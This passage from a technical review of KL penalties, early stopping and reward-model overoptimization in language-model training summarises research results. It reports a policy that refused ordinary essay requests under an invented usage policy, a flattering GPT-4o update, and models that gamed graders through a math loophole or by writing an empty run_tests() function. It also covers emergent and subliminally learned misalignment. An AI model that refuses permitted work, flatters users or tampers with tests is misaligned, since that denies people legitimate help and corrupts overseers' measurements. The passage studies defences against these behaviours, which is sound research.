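2. Have people compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference's, on prompts outside the training set.
3. Take the KL of the best checkpoint as the budget.
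4. Train a few runs with fixed coefficients or a controller aimed at that budget, label their checkpoints too, and keep the best one.

Widely spaced checkpoints are enough. If each checkpoint has twice the KL of the last and the peak lies within the range, at least one checkpoint has a KL within a factor of 1.41 of the KL at the peak. By the reinforcement learning formula, that checkpoint keeps at least 98% of the peak gain. Finer spacing would need many more labels to be useful. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a difference of one or two points. When two checkpoints look equally good, the one with the lower KL is the safer choice.

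Ziegler and colleagues collected such labels at a steady rate throughout training. Labelers saw two responses from the initial model and two from the current policy and picked the best of the four. Since these labels describe the policy's current outputs, they can also help retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a run into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add *bd* ln *k* to the gold score at distance *d*. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up. They tested neither assumption.

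Developers who want to stop runs automatically need a rule that tolerates noise. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after two consecutive declines in an independent evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulation, this rule caught 99% of the runs that over-optimized and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38% of the over-optimizing runs. Stopping after one decline risked reacting to noise, and a rule that required four declines almost never triggered.

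The best number of declines depends on how often the evaluation runs. The simulated peaks came 55% to 75% of the way through training, and the evaluation ran every 15%, so there was rarely time for four declines. Evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, and evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. The researchers programmed the rise and fall into the simulation, so these numbers are better evidence of the rule's timing than of how well it would work on real runs.

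The judge can be wrong as well. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, and these policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. When the researchers read the best policy's outputs, they found that it refused ordinary requests, such as writing essays, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated it highly, and it scored about 90% on a creative writing benchmark. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have shipped this model.

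People can miss problems too. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users to an extreme degree, and withdrew it three days later. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in the trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but no evaluation measured flattery.

If fresh labels are unavailable, a developer can split the existing preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, and optimize against only one of them. Lambert describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic with two 52-billion-parameter models. The developer can use the second model to detect errors specific to the comparisons in the first half, but not a preference for flattery present in both halves.

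### A fair test against early stopping

Many papers measure the benefit of a penalty by comparing the end of a penalized run with the end of an unpenalized one. This overstates the benefit, because the unpenalized run has usually gone well past its peak.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) shows the size of the effect in a small example, where training raises the proxy 1 − *e*^(−θ) by changing a single number θ that starts at zero. The true objective is the proxy minus 0.15θ. The true value peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy rises from 0.847 to 0.969 between those steps.

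Adding a penalty of *L*θ to the proxy makes the optimizer settle at θ = −ln *L*. The best choice of *L* is 0.15, which gives a true value of 0.565. The penalty seems to improve the result by 26% when compared with the last step of the unpenalized run, but it gives no improvement over step 10 of that run.

Even a crude stopping rule removes most of the penalty's apparent advantage. With some noise in the evaluations, stopping when the true value no longer improved gave an average of 0.560. Stopping when the *proxy* no longer improved gave 0.547, but this worked only because this proxy levels off soon after the true value peaks, whereas many learned proxies keep rising.

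When the optimizer can adjust only one number, a penalty can't beat early stopping, because both methods move along the same line. The methods take different paths when there is more than one number to adjust, and either can do better. Early stopping did slightly better in the three-direction example from the section on quadratic penalties. For a language model, only an experiment can show which works better.

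A fair experiment compares gold scores at equal KL from the same initial model. If the penalized runs lie above the unpenalized run's curve, the penalty provides a benefit that early stopping can't. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its algorithm with PPO in a similar way, plotting final reward on new prompts against KL for a range of penalty coefficients. The two curves nearly coincided. But the scores came from a reward model, so the plot shows only how much reward each algorithm gains per nat of KL. Testing whether the penalty protects against overoptimization would require the same plot with gold or human labels.

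KL is a poor common scale for methods that use it very differently, such as best-of-*n* and PPO, so the experiment should also compare each method's best checkpoint, wherever it occurs.

Both methods should also use the same reward model, prompts and seeds, and their learning rates should be tuned with equal effort. PPO's clipping should be on in both or off in both. Each method should get the same number of labelled checkpoints, because picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Among ten equally good checkpoints, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. Labelling the chosen checkpoints again on new prompts removes this bias.

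If the two methods produce equally good results, early stopping is preferable because it takes less compute to tune. One unpenalized run covers the whole range of distances from the reference model, while a penalty needs a separate run for each coefficient. The unpenalized run also needs the reference model in memory only to measure KL.

The penalty's advantage is that a run can settle near its budget, so noticing the problem late does less damage. In the one-number example, half the best coefficient gives a true value of 0.54 and twice the best coefficient gives 0.52, however long training continues. Without a penalty, the true value is 0.449 by step 60 and still falling. A developer who can collect labels only occasionally should therefore keep a penalty, even if it doesn't improve the best attainable quality, and still use the labels to choose the final checkpoint.

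## Measuring what a uniform penalty costs in capability

Even at its best strength, a uniform penalty limits some changes that the proxy scored correctly. In the three-direction example, the optimizer achieved less than half of the attainable gain with the best coefficient. The size of this loss depends on how unevenly the proxy's errors are spread across the directions.

### The ideal coefficient for one direction

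Take a direction in which the proxy and the true objective have the same curvature *h*. At the start the true slope is *s* and the proxy's slope is *s* + *e*, where *e* is the slope error. Nobody knows either number, but suppose that both vary independently around zero, with variance *V*ₛ for the true slope and *V*ₑ for the error. Under a Tikhonov penalty with coefficient *L*, the optimizer moves by

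*d* = (*s* + *e*) / (*h* + *L*)

The true gain from this move is *sd* − ½*hd*². The average of *s*(*s* + *e*) is *V*ₛ and the average of (*s* + *e*)² is *V*ₛ + *V*ₑ, so

average true gain = *V*ₛ / (*h* + *L*) − ½ *h* (*V*ₛ + *V*ₑ) / (*h* + *L*)²

This is largest when *h* + *L* = *h*(*V*ₛ + *V*ₑ)/*V*ₛ, which gives the ideal coefficient:

*L* = *h* × *V*ₑ / *V*ₛ

With this coefficient, the optimizer moves *V*ₛ/(*V*ₛ + *V*ₑ) as far as it would without the penalty, which is the share of the slope's variance that is not error. If the proxy's slope is always right, the ideal coefficient is zero. If half of the variance is error, the coefficient equals the curvature and the move is half as long.

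When the true curvature is *k* instead of *h*, the same derivation gives *L* = *k*(1 + *V*ₑ/*V*ₛ) − *h*. A direction that is flat in the proxy but sharply curved in the true objective therefore needs a penalty coefficient of about *k*, even if the proxy's slope is exactly right, because the penalty has to supply the missing curvature.

A single coefficient suits every direction when the data for a least-squares fit contain random noise and the best point is, on average, equally far away in every direction. The true slope's variance is then proportional to *h*² and the error's variance to *h*, so the curvature cancels out of the formula. One coefficient can therefore be enough for ridge regression, though it may not be for a penalty on a flawed proxy.

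### One coefficient for two directions

Suppose two directions both have a curvature of 1 and a true slope with a variance of 1. The slope error has a variance of 0.1 in the first direction and 3.9 in the second, so the ideal coefficients are 0.1 and 3.9. If both directions must share a coefficient, the best value here is their average, 2.

| Coefficient | Gain in the accurate direction | Gain in the inaccurate direction | Total |
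|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.450 | −1.450 | −1.000 |
| 0.1 for both | 0.455 | −1.116 | −0.661 |
| 2 for both | 0.272 | 0.061 | 0.333 |
| 3.9 for both | 0.181 | 0.102 | 0.283 |
| 0.1 and 3.9 | 0.455 | 0.102 | 0.557 |

The compromise penalty loses 40% of the gain in each direction. It shrinks every move to a third of its unpenalized size, when the right fractions would have been 91% in one direction and 20% in the other.

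Accurate directions may greatly outnumber inaccurate ones. With nine accurate directions and one inaccurate one, the best shared coefficient is 0.48. The accurate directions then lose only 7% of their gain, but the inaccurate one goes from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.44. A developer who tunes a single coefficient for the best overall result may therefore accept substantial losses in the few inaccurate directions.

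### A task that contradicts what the model knows

The clearest measurement of the cost comes from *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The paper tested ways for a company that sells fine-tuning to prevent this, including a KL penalty towards the original model, measured on the training examples. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so there was no reward model to exploit.

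To see what each defence cost on harmless tasks, they wrote algebra problems in four tiers. Tier 0 uses ordinary arithmetic. Tier 1 swaps the meanings of plus and times, so that 4 + 2 is 8, and the higher tiers change more operators. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Tier | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1 |
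|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

The model learned none of the three changed tiers with the penalty, but it learned all three with every other defence tested on these problems. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are far too large to be noise.

The zeros are more extreme than you would expect from the penalty's formula. If the original model gives the new answer a probability of one in a million, the best trade-off between imitating that answer and a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 still gives it about 69%. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its coefficient implies, for instance if the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the main loss. One pass over the data may also have been too short. A smaller coefficient might have let the model learn, but the comparison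 used only 0.1.

A second harmless task had the opposite result. The model answered questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary training and 44.6% after training with the penalty. The results probably differ because Faroese adds to what the model had already learned, while the swapped operators contradict it. The answers were also extracts from a text in the prompt, so the original model may not have given them very low probabilities.

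Kaczér and colleagues varied the coefficient on the harmful datasets. They wanted to stop bad behaviour from spreading without blocking the narrow task itself, so they counted failure to learn that task as a cost. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions like those in training:

| KL coefficient | Code: general | Code: trained task | Medical: general | Medical: trained task |
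|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On the code dataset, a coefficient of 0.03 prevents 87% of the spread with almost no loss of learning. No coefficient achieves both on the medical dataset, where 0.03 prevents only half of the spread, and 0.1 prevents 92% but also removes nearly a third of the learning. A developer can't assume that a coefficient that preserved learning on one task will preserve it on the next.

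They also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, using GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy was 66.3% before training and 90.7% after training without a penalty. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, accuracy after training was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%. These are averages over three seeds on only 100 problems, so the three-point drop at 0.1 could be chance, but the drops at 0.3 and 1 are clear.

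### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Long responses make a given coefficient much more restrictive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The reference policy incurs no penalty and scores at least 0, so the best penalized policy must also score at least 0 after its penalty. Its reward is at most 1, so its penalty, β times the KL, can't exceed 1. Its KL over the whole response, however long it is, can't exceed 1/β.

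With β at 0.1, this limit is 10 nats for the whole response. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens then has 0.001 nats per token, enough to shift one word in twenty from a probability of 50% to 60%. The same 10 nats would allow five such shifts for every token of a 100-token summary. (GRPO rescales its rewards, which changes the exact limit but not its dependence on length.)

Lambert writes that many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty partly because checkable rewards are more reliable and partly because training runs are longer. Without the penalty, the policy can explore further from where it began. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN, as well as the GLM and Kimi recipes from the first section.

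Papers from 2026 differ on whether to use a penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It sets the penalty coefficient to zero because the starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, and a penalty would discourage both behaviours. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, keeps a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization.

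Both choices fit the formula for the ideal coefficient. When a program checks the answer, the slope error has little variance and the coefficient should be small. The quality of a peer review is much harder to check, so the coefficient should be larger. But a recipe without a penalty is weak evidence of how much the penalty would have reduced capability, because developers usually change several other things at the same time.

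In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters, with penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0. The models learned instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, with rewards that a program could check. Compared with no penalty, a coefficient of 0.05 made little difference to gains on the trained task or losses on other tasks, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

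### Staying close to the original model preserves abilities

A penalty that blocks new behaviour can still be worth using if it keeps a model from losing old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model's KL divergence from its starting point predicts how much it forgets. They measured the KL only on the new task, so a developer can track it without testing any old skills.

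Most of their evidence comes from a small network that they trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and tested how well it still recognized clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different policies were perfect. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others trained the network to imitate one arbitrary choice of correct labels.

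All the runs fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL, and that curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. For a three-billion-parameter language model, a curve relating forgetting to KL explained 71% of the variation.

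Reinforcement learning forgot less than imitation, although these runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning from its own outputs, so that training mostly makes it do more of what it already does. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture, and the original network answers "4" with a probability of 40%, "8" with 10%, and some odd digit with 50%. Removing the odd labels and rescaling the rest gives 80% and 20%, a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original. Training on the label "8" alone also gives perfect answers, but the resulting policy is 2.3 nats from the original.

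"RL's Razor" proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting one. It also works out the labels that would keep a small network as close as possible to its starting point. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on how far the network moves from its starting point than on the training algorithm.

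Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on language models and found a weaker relation. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation in forgetting. Correlating ranks instead of values gives 0.54, so the weaker relation isn't due to the outliers, which were some enormous KLs on the arithmetic puzzles.

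Their figures show where the prediction fails:

| Model, task and method | KL on the new task | Average loss on other tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general knowledge, imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge, imitating its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge, imitating a larger model | 48.4 | 28.9 |

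The first run showed a lot of forgetting at a small KL, while the second showed none even though its KL was more than 20 times as large. For each model and task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss. But of the two imitation methods, the one with the smaller KL caused more forgetting in four of the six cases. A developer can use KL on the new task as a warning sign when comparing similar runs, but can't use it to set one safe limit for all tasks.

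In both studies, reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the starting policy without a KL penalty, so neither shows that the penalty is necessary to prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning may not stay close when the new behaviour is very different from the old. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it also began to forget once the new target was far enough from the starting policy. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't tend to stay close in the same way, which helps explain why an output penalty protected so many facts in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier.

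The penalty doesn't measure changes on prompts outside training, so it can miss losses in capability there. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, got worse on public language benchmarks even though its training objective included a KL penalty. According to Lambert, OpenAI fixed this by adding a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text.

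### How to measure the cost

A developer can measure both the cost and the benefit by training the same model at several coefficients:

1. Train with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using the same prompts and at least three seeds for each.
2. Measure the gain on the target skill, which is the score after training minus the score before. Use new problems and a better judge than the proxy.
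3. Measure the average drop on skills outside the training. Chen and colleagues included tests of safety, because fine-tuning often erodes it.
4. Measure diversity. Sample 16 responses to each prompt at a fixed temperature and count the distinct answers or approaches. If a program can check the answers, also record how often at least one of the 16 is correct.

The target problems should include some that the starting model almost never solves, and the developer should report scores on those separately. If Kaczér and colleagues had tested only ordinary arithmetic, the KL penalty would have looked like an improvement. An average over mostly familiar problems would likewise hide much of the penalty's harm to capability.

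The test sets also need to be large enough to detect a small drop in accuracy. With accuracy near 90%, the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 100 problems has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 1,000 problems each, the standard error is 1.4 points, just small enough to detect a 3-point drop.

Each run should continue until its score on the target skill levels off, and the comparison should use its best checkpoint. Lambert notes that a higher penalty can mean more training to reach the same point. That extra training uses more computation, but the penalty reduces capability only if the score levels off lower than it would without the penalty.

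The developer can then plot the drop and the diversity against the gain for each coefficient to compare the tradeoffs. If a lower coefficient raises the gain and leaves the other two measures unchanged, the stronger penalty preserved nothing that the tests could detect. The developer should then choose the lower coefficient, provided the reward is trustworthy. With a learned reward model, the comparison also needs the gold or human labels from the previous section, because a weaker penalty may let the policy exploit errors in the reward model that these skill tests don't cover.

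## Penalizing only the directions where the proxy is wrong

In the three-direction example, the best uniform penalty gained 0.455 out of a possible 1.0. A coefficient of 10 on the harmful direction B alone would have gained almost the full 1.0. But a developer who mistook C for B and put the penalty there would have ended at −49.5. The developer can't distinguish B from C using the proxy alone, so they need other information.

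Information about which directions to penalize can come from the data behind the reward model, from a training run known to be clean, from a description of the unwanted trait, or from a prompt under which the model already behaves well.

### Where the comparisons are sparse

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about features that its training comparisons hardly cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this for a reward θᵀφ, where φ lists a response's features and θ their weights. People compare *n* pairs of responses, and the usual estimate θ̂ is the one that makes their choices most likely. If *x*ᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in pair *i*, the matrix

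*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

records how well the data cover each direction. With high probability,

√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ *S* (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ *b*

where *b* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Now take a response whose features differ from those of some baseline response by *v*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in its estimated advantage over the baseline is at most *b*√(*v*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*v*). Subtracting this gives a pessimistic score:

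θ̂ᵀ*v* − *b* √( *v*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *v* )

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, each between responses that differ by one unit of a single feature, and *b* is 0.1:

| Feature | Comparisons | Estimated weight | Largest likely error | Pessimistic score for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps | 990 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Long quotations | 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

An optimizer that maximizes the plain estimates fills its answers with quotations, even though people may dislike them. If it maximizes the pessimistic scores instead, it writes clear steps.

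Unlike a Tikhonov penalty, which grows with the square of the distance, this penalty grows in proportion to the distance. It therefore blocks a move when the estimated slope is smaller than the uncertainty, and otherwise only makes the move less rewarding.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the data cover the right features, a policy that picks the response with the highest pessimistic score falls short of the best policy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. If the policy uses the plain estimates instead, the average shortfall in some cases is at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons people make, because the policy can pick a rarely compared response whose estimate is highest by luck.

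As with χPO, the guarantee covers only errors from too few comparisons, not flaws in the labelers' preferences.

### Uncertainty penalties for neural reward models

A neural reward model learns its own features, so developers have to approximate the uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. AdvPO builds a matrix like *S* from the reward model's training data and its last-layer features. UWO trains several reward models and lowers a response's score when the models score it differently. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

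Their own method, SignCert-PO, needs neither the data nor extra reward models. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for its group, and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates how far the reward model's final layer of weights would have to move to reverse that:

Δ = |score − group average| / (distance of the response's features from the group's average features)

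It then multiplies the response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but the first one's features are a distance of 1 from the group's average and the second one's are a distance of 10. Δ is then 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With ε at 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training makes the second, more unusual response less likely despite its high score.

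This amounts to replacing *S* with the identity matrix. SignCert-PO thus assumes that the final weights are equally uncertain in every direction, whereas AdvPO estimates that uncertainty from data. The assumption seems good enough to be useful, since the proxy and gold reward models agreed more often on whether a response was above or below average when its Δ was larger.

The percentages below are win rates against human-written or reference answers, judged by a gold model:

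| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
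| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the best result in five of the six settings, though its lead was small with the 3B models. The ensemble method, UWO, did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tasks. UWO used smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't help on the Pythia 1B task. Ensembles also miss mistakes that all their members share, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed in 2024.

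Ono and colleagues also compared SignCert-PO with early stopping. On summaries, the gold reward of ordinary training peaked at a KL of about 100 nats, and even that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final reward, so stopping early could not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, however. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

### Directions from a clean run

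A developer can also start from the directions that are safe. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train a model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning. They then restrict reinforcement learning to the main directions in which the clean run changed the weights. For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

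1. Subtract the starting weights from the weights after the clean run, which gives Δ*W*.
2. Break Δ*W* into a sum of simple parts σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Here *u*ᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, *v*ᵢ is the input pattern that triggers it, and σᵢ is the size of the change.
3. Keep the *K* output directions with the largest σᵢ. This *K* is the rank.
4. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along these directions, and multiply each component by that direction's share of the retained σ values.

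With *K* = 2 and σ values of 6 and 3, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. If a gradient has components of 3 along each trusted direction and 10 along an untrusted output direction, they become 2, 1 and 0. This works like an infinitely strong penalty on every untrusted output direction. The method does not restrict the input patterns, so the model can still learn to produce the trusted changes in new situations.

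They chose this constraint after comparing a clean run with one in which the model learned to cheat. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight change stayed similar in the clean run, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the cheating run the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

To test the method, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. The true reward is the score when the loophole is absent:

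| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training ended at zero, losing both its gains and what the model could do before. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep gradients, also ended at zero. In ordinary training, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, a sign that the model had found the loophole. With rank 1, the proxy reward never got that high in 400 steps, but with ranks 5 and 10 it did after about 200. Higher ranks give weaker protection, though they allow a slightly better peak.

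The batch settings suggest that two epochs are about 190 steps, so the table probably ends just before ranks 5 and 10 begin to fail. Projection also shortens the gradient, so some of the delay may be due to slower learning. The study has no run with a lower learning rate to test this. The result is promising, but it comes from a preliminary workshop paper on one model and one loophole, so it is not yet a reason to rely on the method.

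The method also needs clean examples of the task. These are easy to get for mathematics but much harder for tasks where nobody can check the answers, and those are the tasks with the least reliable proxies.

### A trait the developer can name

Sometimes the developer already knows what might go wrong. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. A teacher model, given a system prompt that makes it love owls or behave maliciously, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers often acquires the trait. This is distillation, in which a student imitates a teacher's outputs, so there is no reward to exploit. But the developer's problem is similar because the training objective is flat with respect to the trait, and the student drifts in that direction.

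Their remedy, corridor regularization, reduces the trait to a single number and keeps that number within a narrow range. To construct the number, they use the original student model:

1. Write a set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't.
2. Measure the log-probability of every answer under several system prompts that induce the trait and several neutral ones.
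3. For each question and prompt, subtract the average for the neutral answers from the average for the trait answers.
4. Find the direction that separates the trait-inducing prompts from the neutral ones in these differences. The model's position along this direction is its trait coordinate *c*.

Every five training steps, they measure *c* under the student's normal system prompt and add the penalty

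λ · max( 0, |*c* − *c*₀| − *w* )²

where *c*₀ is the coordinate before training and *w* is half the width of the corridor. The penalty is zero inside the corridor. Outside, it is a Tikhonov penalty along one direction. The free band turned out not to matter much, because an ordinary squared penalty on *c* − *c*₀ reduced the owl preference just as well.

For malicious behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

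| Method | Misaligned answers | Change in accuracy on the number task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | – |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 0.0 |
| KL, coefficient 0.5 | 26.29% | −0.7 |
| KL, coefficient 1 | 20.06% | −3.5 |
| KL, coefficient 2 | 9.87% | −8.8 |
| KL, coefficient 5 | 3.57% | −12.3 |

KL can reduce the trait even further than the corridor, but it greatly hinders the task because it also penalizes learning the number sequences, which the corridor does not. This setting is close to the best case for a direction-specific penalty, since the trait contributes almost nothing to the task. Even so, the corridor lowered task accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in Llama models trained on data from animal-loving teachers.

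Without a penalty, the student mentioned owls in 15.4% of its answers, and the corridor reduced this to 2.0%. Constraining a random direction at right angles to the trait only reduced it to 13.0%, as expected. Surprisingly, constraining a direction built from the same questions with shuffled answer labels reduced it to 2.6%. Much of the protection may therefore come from keeping the model's answers to animal questions from changing, and less from finding the right direction.

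Developers can cover further traits by summing the penalties. When the teacher was both malicious and fond of owls, a joint corridor reduced misaligned answers from 43% to zero and owl mentions from 21% to 1.7%.

### KL on selected tokens

A trait can also show up in a small part of the vocabulary. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) teach a model to refuse harmful requests by changing the probabilities of only 50 tokens. They make a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations, so that it refuses everything. They then find the tokens the teacher favours most relative to the original model, and train the student on harmful requests with a reverse KL loss over only those tokens. This loss pulls the student towards the refusing teacher, whereas the usual KL penalty pulls it back to a reference policy.

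Applying the loss only to the selected tokens preserved more mathematics and coding ability than applying it to the whole vocabulary. The average score was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher for two Qwen models and 2.3 to 3.9 points higher for two Llama models.

The choice of tokens is critical. When Li and colleagues picked them from the original model's responses to harmless requests instead of the teacher's, the list for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was mostly line breaks. Training then raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

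A penalty towards a reference policy should also use a different formula if it covers only selected tokens. Over the full vocabulary, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) is smallest when *p* equals *q*, but for a single token, *p* ln(*p*/*q*) is smallest when *p* is *q*/*e*, or about 37% of *q*. The partial sum would therefore push every selected token below its reference probability. Treating all the other tokens as one extra token and including it in the sum fixes this.

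### The same model under another prompt

The developer may not know which trait to block but may trust how the model behaves under its default prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, train a model under one system prompt and apply the KL penalty under another. The training objective is

reward under the training prompt − *w* · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) under the default prompt

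where π₀ is the initial model. To compute the penalty, the current model writes answers with no system prompt, and the initial model scores the same text. The method doesn't extract a direction at all.

It rests on the idea that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so changes to that persona spread across prompts, while changes specific to one prompt do not. Zhao and colleagues found support for this by fine-tuning 120 models under various prompts. The more a training prompt's internal representation differed from the default prompt's, the less the learned behaviour spread to other prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

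For the main test, they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with an exploitable grader. The grader ran a function called run_tests() and accepted a version that the model had written itself, so an empty test function earned full marks. These are averages over four test prompts:

| Method | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50% |
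| KL under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.05% |

An ordinary KL penalty stopped the cheating but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The persona-based penalty stopped nearly all of the cheating and preserved the accuracy gain from training.

The advantage in accuracy is about 4 points, but results for a single prompt varied by 1 to 4 points between seeds. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, and a smaller weight might have preserved more of the gain under ordinary KL. With the persona-based penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough to keep cheating at or below 0.7% under ordinary prompts, and large weights reduced accuracy.

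The model stopped cheating even under the training prompt, where no penalty applied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the model happens to try it, and a model that never cheats under its default prompt rarely cheats under a similar one. That protection would disappear if the exploit were common from the start.

### Reaching the same behaviour by another route

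All these methods leave some directions with little or no penalty, and an optimizer can use them. Suppose an exploit's strength is *a* + 0.1*b*, where the developer has found *a* but not *b*, and the proxy rises by 1 for each unit of strength. With gradient steps at a rate of 0.1, the exploit reaches a strength of about 1 after 10 steps, nearly all of it through *a*. A Tikhonov penalty on *a* with a coefficient of 10 holds *a* at 0.1. But *b* keeps growing slowly, and after about 900 steps the exploit is as strong as before. The penalty only delays the exploit, though in a short test it would have appeared to prevent it.

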